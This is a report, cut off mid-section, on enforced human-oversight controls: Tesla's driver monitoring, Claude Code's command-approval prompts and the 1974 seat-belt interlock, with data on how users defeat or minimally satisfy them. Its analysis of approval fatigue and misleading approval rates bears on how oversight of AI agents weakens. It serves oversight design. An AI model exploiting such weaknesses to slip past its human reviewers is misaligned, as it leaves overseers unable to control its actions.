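# Enforced human oversight in automated products: circumvention, political backlash and what they imply for AI agents

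## What an enforced oversight control is and how people escape it

An enforced oversight control is a feature that withholds or interrupts a function of a product unless the user gives a sign of supervising or complying. For example, a car that steers itself may require the driver to keep looking at the road, and a program that writes and runs software may wait for the user's permission before running a command. Makers and regulators use these controls when automation works well enough to use but still needs supervision. The controls' value depends on how people respond, and some people try to escape them, by means that range from buying a gadget to petitioning a legislature.

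Tesla sells a partial automation system for city streets and motorways. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout (Level 2 in the classification of the engineering body SAE). According to Tesla's owner's-manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a cabin camera monitors the driver's attentiveness, and the driver cannot turn this monitoring off. If the driver repeatedly looks away, a warning appears. When the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the display periodically shows an instruction to apply slight force to the steering wheel. Such alerts, called attention reminders, usually grow stronger if the driver ignores them. If the driver ignores the whole series, the automation switches off for the rest of the drive, which is called a lockout. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its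 warning flashers and slows to a stop. After five lockouts, the vehicle loses the feature for a week.

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or changing files. Anthropic's documentation shows that in Manual mode, a request to run a project's tests brings up an approval prompt that displays the exact command and asks whether to proceed. The command does not run until the user answers. The user can allow it once, allow it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews actions instead of the user. Many commands that only read files never trigger a prompt.

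### The four parts of a control

Both products combine a duty, a proxy signal, a decision rule and a consequence. The Tesla driver's duty is to stay attentive and ready to take over at any moment, and the programmer's is to read a proposed action and judge whether it should run.

No sensor measures attention directly, so each product relies on a measurable proxy. According to Tesla's manual page for *Autosteer*, an older lane-keeping feature, the car detects hands by the slight resistance it meets as the steering wheel turns. That resistance is taken as a sign that a hand is on the wheel and that the driver is watching the road, but either inference can be wrong. The car can also fail to detect an attentive driver. Cristovao notes in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*, an article on an enthusiast site, that it sometimes issues a reminder to an attentive driver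 whose hands are already on the wheel. For an approval prompt, the proxy is a key press, which shows little more than that someone was at the keyboard.

The decision rule turns the signal into a verdict. UN Regulation No 171, whose 2024 text sets conditions for approving driver assistance systems, gives an example. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must tell the driver to look at the road once the driver's gaze has been elsewhere for five seconds. Within three more seconds it must strengthen that request with sound or vibration, and within another five it must order the driver to take control. It must begin bringing itself to a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first strengthened request, so a driver who never looks back has at most 18 seconds before the stop begins. A similar sequence applies to hands, with a five-second limit that the maker may extend to ten if the car can confirm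 that the driver is not looking away. Looking back at the road resets the verdict after an interval that depends on the situation and may be as short as 200 milliseconds. That is enough time to register a gaze but may be too little for the driver to understand the traffic scene. Makers must also deal with drivers who repeatedly glance away.

These rules are already changing. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed standards that permit hands-off driving on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a notice from the European Transport Safety Council. Systems that don't require hands on the wheel have to rely more on the driver's gaze to check attention.

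The consequence is what happens after a failed check. The UN regulation requires makers to block the system until the car is next started if prolonged inattention has led to more than one of these emergency responses. A car's control interrupts the driver only when the signal goes missing, so an attentive driver whose sensor works well may hardly notice it. A coding agent's approval prompt has to interrupt the user to get the signal, so it burdens careful users as often as careless ones.

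### Ways out

Defeating a control means disabling it or feeding it a false signal, against its maker's intention. Devices for this purpose exist, and Tesla treats using them as a breach of its terms for which the owner may permanently lose the feature.

Minimal compliance is harder to detect because the person breaks no rule. They give the control the signal it requires without the attention that the signal is meant to show. The practice is older than self-steering cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described a classic method of keeping plant operators attentive to a steady process by making them write its readings in a log. She observed that this fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

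A permitted opt-out uses settings that the product itself offers. In Claude Code, a user who wants no further prompts for a type of shell command can save a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. Claude Code also has a mode that skips approval prompts altogether, which Anthropic advises using only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. Employers can block both this mode and auto mode for their staff. A user may exempt a test command as a considered judgement, after reading it twenty times, or as evasion, just to be rid of the prompt, and the saved rule is identical in both cases.

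People can also abandon the product, or its automated part, and do the work themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Whether abandonment does harm depends on how well people do the task unaided, which a count of defeated controls does not measure.

Political repeal removes the control for everyone, including people who never minded it. In 1974, for example, the US Congress ended a rule that had led carmakers to build cars that would not start until front-seat occupants buckled up.

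The distinction matters because fixing one kind of escape may not fix another. A sensor that resists false signals does not stop a driver from holding the wheel and daydreaming. It may also lead some people who would have defeated the old sensor to give up the feature or complain to their representatives.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Laziness does not explain all of this, because even people who are trying to stay attentive have difficulty. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He simulated their task in a laboratory with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps, and subjects had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour,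 then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of such research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's subjects. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. An attention reminder in a car partly interrupts drivers and partly urges them to pay attention, and Mackworth's results suggest that only the interruption is likely to help much.

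Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from the background, or their criterion may shift, so that they want more evidence before they report anything. Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about which of these happens. Klein and Feltmate stress a further explanation, that the observer sometimes stops attending to the display altogether, by looking away or by thinking of something else. These differences matter a great deal for a driver-monitoring camera, which can detect when the driver looks away from the road but has much less evidence when the driver's mind wanders while looking ahead, or when the driver has become slow to treat something odd as a reason to act.

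Bainbridge applied the half-hour limit to control-room operators. If nobody can watch for rare abnormalities for long, an automatic alarm has to do it, and someone must then notice when the alarm fails. She saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. The computer decides faster and weighs more factors, so operators cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The skills operators need to take over also decay through disuse. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

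Approval prompts avoid part of this problem. A prompt is conspicuous, so the user cannot overlook it the way a radar operator overlooks a faint echo. The user can still misjudge it, and approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a user answers many prompts.

Researchers call this kind of misjudgement automation bias. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported positions on a map in a simulated flight. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. On six of 100 events the aid stayed silent, leaving the student as the only safeguard. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. Over all 100 events,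 however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The students had nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pilots or engineers.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency about automation arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as the joystick did here. Mackworth's subjects had nothing else to do and their performance still declined, so human supervisors seem to be unreliable safeguards whether they are busy or idle.

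### Four possible causes of resistance

These limits explain why supervision lapses, but not why people actively resist being made to supervise. That resistance has four main possible explanations.

One reason people resist these controls is the effort they require. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. If effort drives resistance, escapes should become more common as demands become more frequent or take longer to satisfy. False alarms also cause resentment, because drivers who are already watching the road feel insulted by a reminder to watch it. If that resentment drives escapes, better sensing should reduce them even if the duty to watch stays the same.

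If trust in the automation drives escapes, they should instead increase as people accumulate uneventful hours and come to see the check as pointless. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk among the influences on whether operators use automation, but caution that interactions between these factors and large individual differences make prediction difficult. Skitka's results fit poorly with a simple trust account. The students in her study estimated that the aid's directives were about 82 percent accurate, when the true figure was 94, yet they followed most of its wrong advice. People's stated views of a machine's reliability may therefore be poor predictors of how they treat its output.

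The last possible explanation is that people resent losing freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm's reactance theory holds that people who believe they are free to choose will react when someone removes or threatens that choice. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes reactance as an unpleasant state that drives people to restore the freedom, even to their own detriment. They may refuse to comply, or want to do the restricted thing more. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* applies the idea to students who must exercise with an app that monitors them, and treats proneness to reactance as a trait that varies between people. Unlike the other explanations, reactance theory predicts that some users will fight a control that takes only a second and never misfires, but accept the same check if they chose it.

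The causes overlap, since a false alarm also takes effort to deal with and a prompt that feels pointless may also feel like an imposition. Separating them requires evidence where one factor changes and the others stay the same.

### Counting escapes

Any statement of how often people escape a control needs a denominator, because the same behavior can look rare or nearly universal depending on which one is used. On six further events in Skitka's experiment, the aid gave advice that the reliable instruments contradicted. All but one of the students with the aid followed wrong advice at least once. The group averaged 3.92 times out of six, or about 65 percent, and 23.1 percent followed it every time. Measured against all 100 events, the error rate was about 4 percent.

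Surveys of drivers usually report how many have evaded a control at least once, which counts a single experiment years ago the same as a daily habit. Product logs instead give more weight to heavy users. Suppose nine programmers each answer ten approval prompts with care, while a tenth answers 910 without reading them. Then 91 percent of prompts go unread, even though 90 percent of users are careful. Counts by vehicle can also combine several people's behavior. Tesla adds up lockouts across everyone who drives the car, so a suspension does not identify an inattentive person.

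Even with the right denominator, a high approval rate for a coding agent's prompts does not prove inattention. If 5 of 1,000 prompts propose something dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the other 995, a rate of 99.5 percent. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has a rate only half a percentage point higher, but stops none of the dangerous actions. A third reviewer who refuses 20 prompts at random approves 98 percent and so looks the strictest, yet would stop on average only one of the 50 dangerous actions in every 10,000 prompts.

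Short records are worse evidence. At the same rate of danger, a run of 200 prompts has about a 37 percent chance of containing no dangerous action, in which case even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve every prompt. A better measure is the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer refuses, but computing it requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. Even then, five dangerous prompts are too few to judge by, because a reviewer who catches each one with a probability of 80 percent will catch all five about a third of the time.

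## Controls that block operation: the 1974 seat-belt interlock

The seat-belt interlock kept a car from starting until the people in its front seats had buckled up. It is an unusually good test of an enforced oversight control because researchers could see from the roadside whether drivers complied, without relying on the device's own signal. In 1974 and 1975 they counted tens of thousands of belts this way.

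The interlock also required drivers only to buckle up, which is simpler than paying attention. A belt protects a resentful driver in a crash as well as a willing one, so minimal compliance does little harm. The main problem is that drivers defeat the interlock, and the belt counts show how much a control can achieve when a large share of its users do so.

### What the rule required

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. Westefeld and Phillips report in *Safety Belt Interlock System* (1975) that in cars from before the 1972 model year, about a fifth of occupants who had a lap belt used it, and one in twenty used a shoulder belt. Their survey was for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards. They cite an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 traffic deaths in 1972.

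NHTSA preferred protection that needed no action from the occupant, above all the airbag. *Buckling Up* (2004), the Transportation Research Board's review of belt technologies, explains that belt devices were a stopgap. From January 1972, carmakers that did not fit automatic protection had to fit a warning light and buzzer. These ran for at least a minute if the car was in gear while the driver or front passenger was unbelted. But the sensor was so simple that people could avoid the buzzer by leaving the belt permanently fastened or pulled out.

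NHTSA intended the interlock to close both evasions. It came with the 1974 model year, in cars built from August 15, 1973. A logic circuit let the starter motor run only if the occupant sat down first and then pulled out or fastened the belt. This sequence had to be repeated for every start, so a belt left buckled since the previous trip no longer counted. A warning sounded if someone unbuckled during the trip.

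The same cars also had a new belt, with a shoulder strap permanently joined to the lap strap and a reel that let the wearer move freely until a crash. Comparisons between 1974 cars and older ones therefore measure the combined effect of the interlock and the new belt.

### Belt use in 1974 cars

The Transportation Research Board summarizes street counts published in 1975 by L. S. Robertson of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. At 138 sites in six metropolitan areas, 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. In 1972 cars, the rate was 25 percent with the buzzer and 23 percent without any reminder, so the buzzer seems to have had almost no effect.

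NHTSA's own survey had similar results. Westefeld and Phillips stationed observers at junctions in 19 cities and checked each car's model year against state registration records. Between February and October 1974 they recorded 29,751 people in the front seats of 1974 cars. Among the drivers, 67 percent wore at least a lap belt, compared with about 28 percent in 1973 cars. The difference was greatest for wearing lap and shoulder belts together, which 41 percent of occupants did in 1974 cars that October, compared with 5 percent in 1973 cars.

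The gain in belt use shrank quickly. In February 1974, 76 percent of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wore some kind of belt, but by October only 51 percent did. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) found that the figure for the same model year was 43 percent in June 1975, still about twice the 20 percent it found in 1973 cars.

Later counts show a smaller difference. Robertson reported in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* that about two-thirds of drivers in 1974 to 1976 models wore no belt, compared with more than three-quarters in older cars. In an NHTSA count in 11 cities, described in Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977), 29.2 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 19.8 percent in new 1977 cars. By then Congress had repealed the rule and allowed dealers to remove the devices, so these figures do not show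 what would have happened if the rule had stayed in force. But most of the decline up to June 1975 came before the repeal.

### How many people defeated it

Westefeld and Phillips also telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. Thirty-three percent reported that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, and another 13 percent said they sometimes or usually fed it a false signal, so 46 percent reported some form of circumvention. The answers are fairly credible, because 65 percent of these drivers said they usually wore a belt, close to the 67 percent whom observers had seen wearing one on the street.

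A defeat rate of 46 percent is compatible with the doubling of belt use. Suppose the 54 percent of drivers who left the interlock alone always wore a belt, and the rest wore one as often as drivers of 1973 cars did, at 28 percent. Overall use would then be 54 percent plus 13 percent, or 67 percent, which is what the observers found. The exact match is partly luck, since people who defeat an interlock probably like belts less than the average driver does. But even if none of them wore one, use would be 54 percent, nearly double the old rate.

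The interlock's effect depends heavily on how many people already comply. Under the same assumptions, belt use at least doubles from 28 percent if no more than about 61 percent of drivers defeat the device. If 90 percent of people already comply, even an interlock that nobody can defeat adds only ten percentage points.

A widely repeated claim is that 41 percent of drivers bypassed the interlock. Its source is a 1974 opinion column, whose writer attributed the figure to a recent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety without giving a sample or a method. The figure may come from Robertson's street count, in which 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts. The columnist may have assumed that the other 41 percent had all bypassed the interlock, but some may have had a faulty one, or unbuckled after starting the car and put up with the warning. The telephone survey is better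 evidence of bypassing because interviewers asked about it directly.

Westefeld and Phillips found that disabled interlocks were more common among people who had owned their 1974 car longer and among those who drove more. Thirty percent of people who had owned their car for up to six months reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40 percent of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. The rate was 28 percent for people who drove less than 10,000 miles a year and 43 percent for those who drove 20,000 or more. The share of cars with a disabled interlock therefore understates the share of driving done without a working one. Drivers also did not always make the choice themselves. Thirty percent of women drove a car with a disabled interlock, but only 5 percent had disabled it themselves.

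When the interviewers asked for reasons, drivers most often cited inconvenience, physical discomfort and the shortness of many trips, each mentioned by 11 or 12 percent of all drivers. Eight percent disliked feeling trapped, and 5 percent opposed the device on principle. These answers suggest that effort mattered more than resentment at losing a freedom, although another 10 percent expressed only a general dislike, which could reflect either.

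In the survey, 7 percent of drivers with a high score on a discomfort index wore both belts, against 72 percent of those who reported no discomfort. Part of that gap comes from how the index measured discomfort, since two of its five items were ways of avoiding the belt because it was uncomfortable.

The interlock also sometimes kept cars from starting when it should not have, which gave even drivers who did not mind wearing belts a reason to disable it. Nineteen percent reported a malfunction, and 9 percent said that their car had failed to start even after they had buckled up. About half of the people with a fault were still driving with it uncorrected. The Day's newspaper report *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* adds that the passenger-seat sensor could mistake luggage or a bag of groceries for a person.

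### Why rental cars misled regulators

NHTSA had tested the interlock before requiring it, but mostly on people driving cars they did not own. The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA-funded study that compared interlocks with reminders before the rule. For that study, *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (1973), Cohen and Brown equipped rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn between September 1972 and January 1973. Counters in the trunk recorded engine starts and belt use, and interviewers questioned 833 drivers as they returned their cars.

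Drivers used belts on 23 percent of trips with no warning system, 51 percent with the buzzer, 49 percent with the new belt and a reminder that checked the sequence, and 56 percent when the interlock was added to these. The differences among the last three figures were not statistically significant. The interlock figure is also suspiciously low for a device meant to prevent starting without a belt. Cohen and Brown acknowledged problems with the counters, and the interlock phase ran over the Christmas holidays and yielded only 94 interviews.

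A larger difficulty was that renters have little to gain from tampering. Disabling an interlock takes effort once and saves effort on every later trip, so an owner who keeps the car for years benefits much more than a traveler who returns it within days. Westefeld and Phillips observed 44,724 people in 1974 rental cars at three US airports and found that 82 percent had fastened a belt. Among 8,699 customers interviewed because they were not wearing the belt properly, only 1 percent had disconnected the interlock and 16 percent had fooled it.

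The short rental period also distorted the comparison between systems. Most renters had neither the time nor the motive to disable the simple buzzer, so it looked almost as effective as the interlock. Private owners had both, and in Robertson's count their belt use was barely higher in cars with the buzzer than in cars without it. The Fayetteville trial therefore hid the interlock's main advantage, which was that it was harder to evade. It also gave regulators no measure of how many owners would eventually evade the interlock.

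In the interviews, about a third of drivers said they would disconnect the system if it came with their own car, and a similar share of owners later reported a disabled interlock. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly as many Fayetteville drivers said the same about the buzzer. Still, drivers' stated intentions about their own cars were a better guide to how many owners would disable the interlock than observed behavior in someone else's car.

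Rental cars did not always have a working control either. At Toronto's airport, where cars had several kinds of belt system, Westefeld and Phillips' inspectors found that 68 percent of the systems they checked did not work. Belt use was 80 percent in cars with working systems and 31 percent in the others. A renter who had never touched the wiring could still get a car in which someone else had disabled the system.

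### NHTSA and the sale of defeat devices

Owners could buy devices to override the interlock. In February 1974 a man in New Jersey complained to his congressman about a letter offering him one for $4.98. The seller appealed to annoyance at false alarms by mentioning the trouble that groceries and briefcases caused on the passenger seat. The seller also appealed to a sense of lost freedom, arguing that the decision to buckle up belonged to the car's owner rather than Congress.

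In an April 1974 reply for NHTSA, *FMVSS Interpretation*, Schneider (1974) wrote that the agency's authority over a new car ended when someone first bought it for use. NHTSA could forbid a dealer to disconnect the interlock as part of the sale, but had "no remedy" against arrangements that owners made afterwards. Schneider added that selling devices to defeat the interlock might be legal, but the agency considered it "reprehensible" because it increased the chances of death and injury, and was looking into what it could do.

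The agency's power therefore covered only a small part of the problem. In the telephone survey, 16 percent of drivers had disabled the interlock themselves, and only 3 percent said a dealer or salesman had done it. The ban may have helped keep the dealers' share low. Another 23 percent of drivers wanted to disable theirs but had not, and only 2 percent of drivers gave the law as their reason for leaving it connected.

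### Milder interlocks and reminders

Because the rule changed during the 1975 model year, Westefeld and Phillips could compare different systems in privately owned cars. Some cars had the interlock. Others, built over a short period, kept the sequence logic and a continuous light and buzzer but had no working interlock. Later cars had a reminder that stopped after four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed owners of all three kinds, as well as some owners whose cars had no warning system at delivery.

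| System at delivery | Drivers interviewed | System disabled | Reported belt use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interlock | 818 | 36% | 50% |
| Continuous reminder with sequence logic | 326 | 20% | 70% |
| Reminder lasting 4 to 8 seconds | 1,061 | 4% | 33% |
| No warning system | 311 | Not applicable | 24% |

Of the three systems, the brief reminder had by far the lowest defeat rate, presumably because few people bother to disable something they can ignore. It also had the least effect, so a low defeat rate is poor evidence that a control works. The continuous reminder had the most effect, which suggests that persistent annoyance can achieve more than outright blocking if fewer people disable it.

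The comparison has weaknesses. The systems were not assigned at random, and interlock owners had kept their cars longer on average, during which time a repeal had made disconnection easier. The gaps were narrower among interviewed drivers whom observers had also seen on the road. Of these, 65 percent wore belts in cars delivered with the continuous reminder, 50 percent with the interlock and 44 percent with the brief reminder. Cars with the brief reminder had the new belt but no interlock, so their figure suggests that the belt accounts for some of the improvement over 1973 cars.

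A trial in company cars also favored milder devices. Appleby and Bintz (1975), in *Seat Belt Use-Inducing System Effectiveness*, fitted hidden counters to cars that employees of the Automobile Club of Southern California drove for work and private trips. Among 29 drivers, average belt use rose from 25 percent of trips with no system to 51 percent with the buzzer and 86 percent with the interlock. Twenty drivers also tried two alternatives, wearing belts on 77 percent of trips with a reminder that checked the sequence and on 81 percent with a device that let the engine start but limited its speed until they buckled up. The differences between the interlock and these two alternatives could have been due to chance.

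Belt use in this trial did not steadily decline over ten weeks, perhaps because the cars belonged to the employer. When the researchers removed the devices from 21 cars, the drivers still wore belts on 49 percent of trips, about twice their original rate. That hints at a lasting habit, but the researchers followed them for three weeks at most. The drivers' own accounts were unreliable, since everyone who answered the question after the removal claimed to buckle up on more than half of trips.

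One employee in a separate part of the study had found a way to get past the interlock without wearing the belt. The interlock's sensor registered belt use on 85 percent of trips, while a second sensor in the buckle registered it on 10 percent. After the researchers connected the interlock to the buckle sensor, the driver's actual use rose to 85 percent. This is a single case, but it shows how much a sensor's reading can differ from the behavior it is meant to measure, and how much a better-placed sensor can improve compliance.

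Interest in interlocks returned decades later. A 2012 law let NHTSA accept them as one way for carmakers to meet safety requirements, and General Motors offered a gearshift interlock on some 2015 models for company fleets. The interlock lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear for up to 30 seconds if a front-seat occupant is unbelted. The delay annoys people who forget or refuse to buckle up, but they can still drive once it ends.

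The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested this device on 32 people in Maryland who had recently received a citation for driving unbelted and admitted to not always wearing a belt. According to The Day, all drove a borrowed Chevrolet with a strong reminder for one week. In the second week, half drove one with the gearshift interlock, while the rest kept the reminder. The participants believed they were comparing trim levels and did not know that anyone was recording their belt use.

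Drivers with the interlock were buckled up for 85 percent of their travel in the first week and 89 percent in the second. Among drivers without it, the share fell from 77 to 69 percent. Much of the interlock's apparent advantage therefore came from the decline in the second group, and with 16 people in each group, a few individuals could have shifted the result. The researchers estimated that the interlock made a driver 21 percent more likely to buckle up at some point in a trip. Six of the 16 drivers with the interlock bypassed it at least once or unbuckled during a trip. If they had not, the estimated increase would have been 24 percent.

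The trial also showed that a blocking control can hinder people who already comply. Another 16 participants said they always wore a belt, but the interlock initially stopped all of them because they usually shifted into gear before buckling up. Even so, about 80 percent of all participants found the gearshift interlock acceptable. Only 32 percent favored one that blocked the ignition, close to the 36 percent of drivers who viewed the original interlock favorably in 1974. More than 80 percent favored stronger reminders.

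From these results the institute estimated that gearshift interlocks could save at least 718 lives a year in the United States, and another 358 if nobody could bypass them. On those figures, bypassing would remove a third of the possible benefit. The true loss could be larger, because the participants returned their cars after a week and, like the renters in Fayetteville, had little reason to disable the device permanently. Company fleets may be a better setting for such a control, because the employer chooses the device, owns the car and can hold employees accountable for tampering. Automotive Fleet's *Gearshift Interlocks Bolster Seat Belt Use* (2017) suggested that fleet managers reconsider gearshift interlocks.

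## Controls that sense hands on the steering wheel

Doing only what a seat-belt interlock requires does little harm, but a driver who does only what a steering-wheel hand sensor requires can leave a moving car unsupervised without the sensor detecting it.

### How the sensor and the alerts work

Some carmakers detect hands on the wheel with capacitive sensors, which register touch, and others with torque sensors, which register only force that turns the wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied drivers of 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars, which relied on torque sensors alone to detect hands. The cars had Autopilot, Tesla's name for Autosteer combined with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. They also had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor the driver at the time.

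A hand resting on the wheel on a straight road may not turn it enough for a torque sensor to detect. But a driver reading a text message can stop a reminder by briefly nudging the wheel.

In these cars the reminders came in stages. First, a small gray icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a written instruction and a flashing blue light but no sound. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone. It then sounded two tones, followed by a continuous one as it slowed. After that, Autopilot stayed off for the rest of the drive. The timing varied with the road and the driver's behavior, and the car sometimes skipped the middle stages.

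Carmakers make the first warnings gentle to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking hard. As a result, the first stage is long, and an inattentive driver may miss it entirely because it relies on a message on a screen. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds.

### The Autopilot Buddy

Companies have sold devices that defeat the hand sensor. In a June 2018 consumer advisory, NHTSA (2018) announced a cease and desist letter to the company that marketed the Autopilot Buddy as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device". The agency objected that the product's main function was to disable a safety feature, the warning drivers get when the car detects no hands on the wheel. It classed such accessories as motor vehicle equipment, which it regulates. The company had until June 29 to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution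 in the United States. Tesla supported the action, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot ‘Nag Reduction Device’ Targeted by U.S. Agency* (2018).

The agency took a firmer position than in 1974, when it conceded that selling devices to defeat the seat-belt interlock might be legal. But the letter applied only to the seller and did not affect devices that drivers already owned.

There is no published sales figure for the Autopilot Buddy, and no reliable estimate of how many drivers use anything like it. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with 103 Tesla drivers in the first half of 2022, reported in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-one described driving hands-free with Autopilot beyond what the system allows, some of them by defeating the sensor. Sixty-three described driving with one hand, partly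 out of comfort and trust and partly to satisfy the sensor. These interviews can't show how many drivers defeat the sensor, because the 21 may include people who used no device, and the participants came from online Tesla communities and were 91 percent men.

The interviews are more useful for showing how a driver can satisfy the sensor without paying attention. One participant admitted to having nodded off with Autopilot on. The car did not detect this because the driver's hands usually stayed on the wheel. Another, who had been using a device to defeat the sensor, nodded off briefly after 17 or 18 hours of driving and decided then to remove the device.

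Most participants also had an early version of Full Self-Driving for city streets. It made so many mistakes that one participant counted 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip. Two people described driving hands-free with it, compared with 21 for Autopilot, and 31 described driving one-handed, compared with 63. That fits the idea that people are more likely to evade oversight when they trust a system, since they supervised the less reliable one more closely. But participants had used Full Self-Driving for less time, eight months on average compared with almost 27 for Autopilot. Tesla had also told them that it would use their driving data to check that they were still eligible, so some may have behaved better for fear of losing access.

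### A month with Autopilot

Mueller's team, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used recordings of 14 people who each had a Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each received 90 minutes of training, an hour of it on the road. Cameras filmed the driver, the screen and the road ahead, and annotators coded the footage from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it.

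The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. They responded to 98 percent of the reminders during the first, silent stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | Alerts that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | Number of lockouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
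| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By week 4, first-stage alerts were 26 percent more frequent than in week 1, and escalated alerts were 64 percent less frequent. The rise in first-stage alerts was statistically significant from week 3. Escalated alerts were so rare that only their week 4 decline was significant, and the smaller declines in weeks 2 and 3 could be due to chance.

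Many of these reminders were false alarms by Tesla's own standard. In 52 percent of the first-stage alerts where annotators could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Eight of the nine lockouts where they could see the hands also began with at least one hand on the wheel.

The share of alerts that began while the driver had a hand on the wheel fell from 80 percent in week 1 to 43 percent in week 4. Combined with the alert rates, those shares imply that reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190. Alerts overall increased modestly, but justified alerts rose nearly fourfold. The calculation is rough because annotators could not code the hands in almost a fifth of first-stage alerts. The number of alerts also varied so much between drivers that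 a few people probably account for much of the total.

Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to return a hand to the wheel in both the first and the last week. But after an alert ended, they took both hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

Around first-stage alerts, the share of time that drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder also grew by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, as did the share spent on phones, food, conversation and other activities unrelated to driving. But the share spent looking at the central screen fell by 8 points, so the share spent looking at the road seems to have changed very little. Part of the shift may have occurred because drivers no longer needed to study an unfamiliar display. Mueller and colleagues measured behavior only around alerts, so their figures do not show how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

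The reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time. This fell to 56 percent during the alert, as they turned to read the screen, and recovered to 74 percent afterwards. The average alert lasted three seconds. When the sensor misses a resting hand, the car may therefore distract a driver who was watching the road.

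Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them once did so within two seconds. Either they had not understood the lockout or the slowdown had not put them off. Mueller and colleagues treat the decline from nine lockouts to one as evidence that the penalty deters drivers. It may well deter them, since the paper also cites a survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. But the decline mostly reflects how one person drove over a month, and the study had no comparison group whose cars lacked lockouts.

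The Tesla study also lacked a comparison with unassisted driving, which a parallel study included. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, also required hands on the wheel. Over three years of data collection, software updates changed first the lane centering and then the attention reminders as well, so the researchers analyzed three groups of drivers, one for each version.

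All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), which summarizes both studies. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which had the updated reminders, did not become more distracted, but its members were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system.

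That result is little evidence of what the new reminders do. After the second group, the researchers began recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, and Reagan said they could not be sure that the software explained the differences. Comparing assisted with unassisted driving is also difficult. People may switch the automation on because they want to eat or answer a message, so the automation may not cause all of the distraction that occurs while it is on.

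### Crashes with hands on the wheel

Neither study was large enough to measure crashes. NHTSA instead started with crashes and examined what the driver and the control had been doing beforehand.

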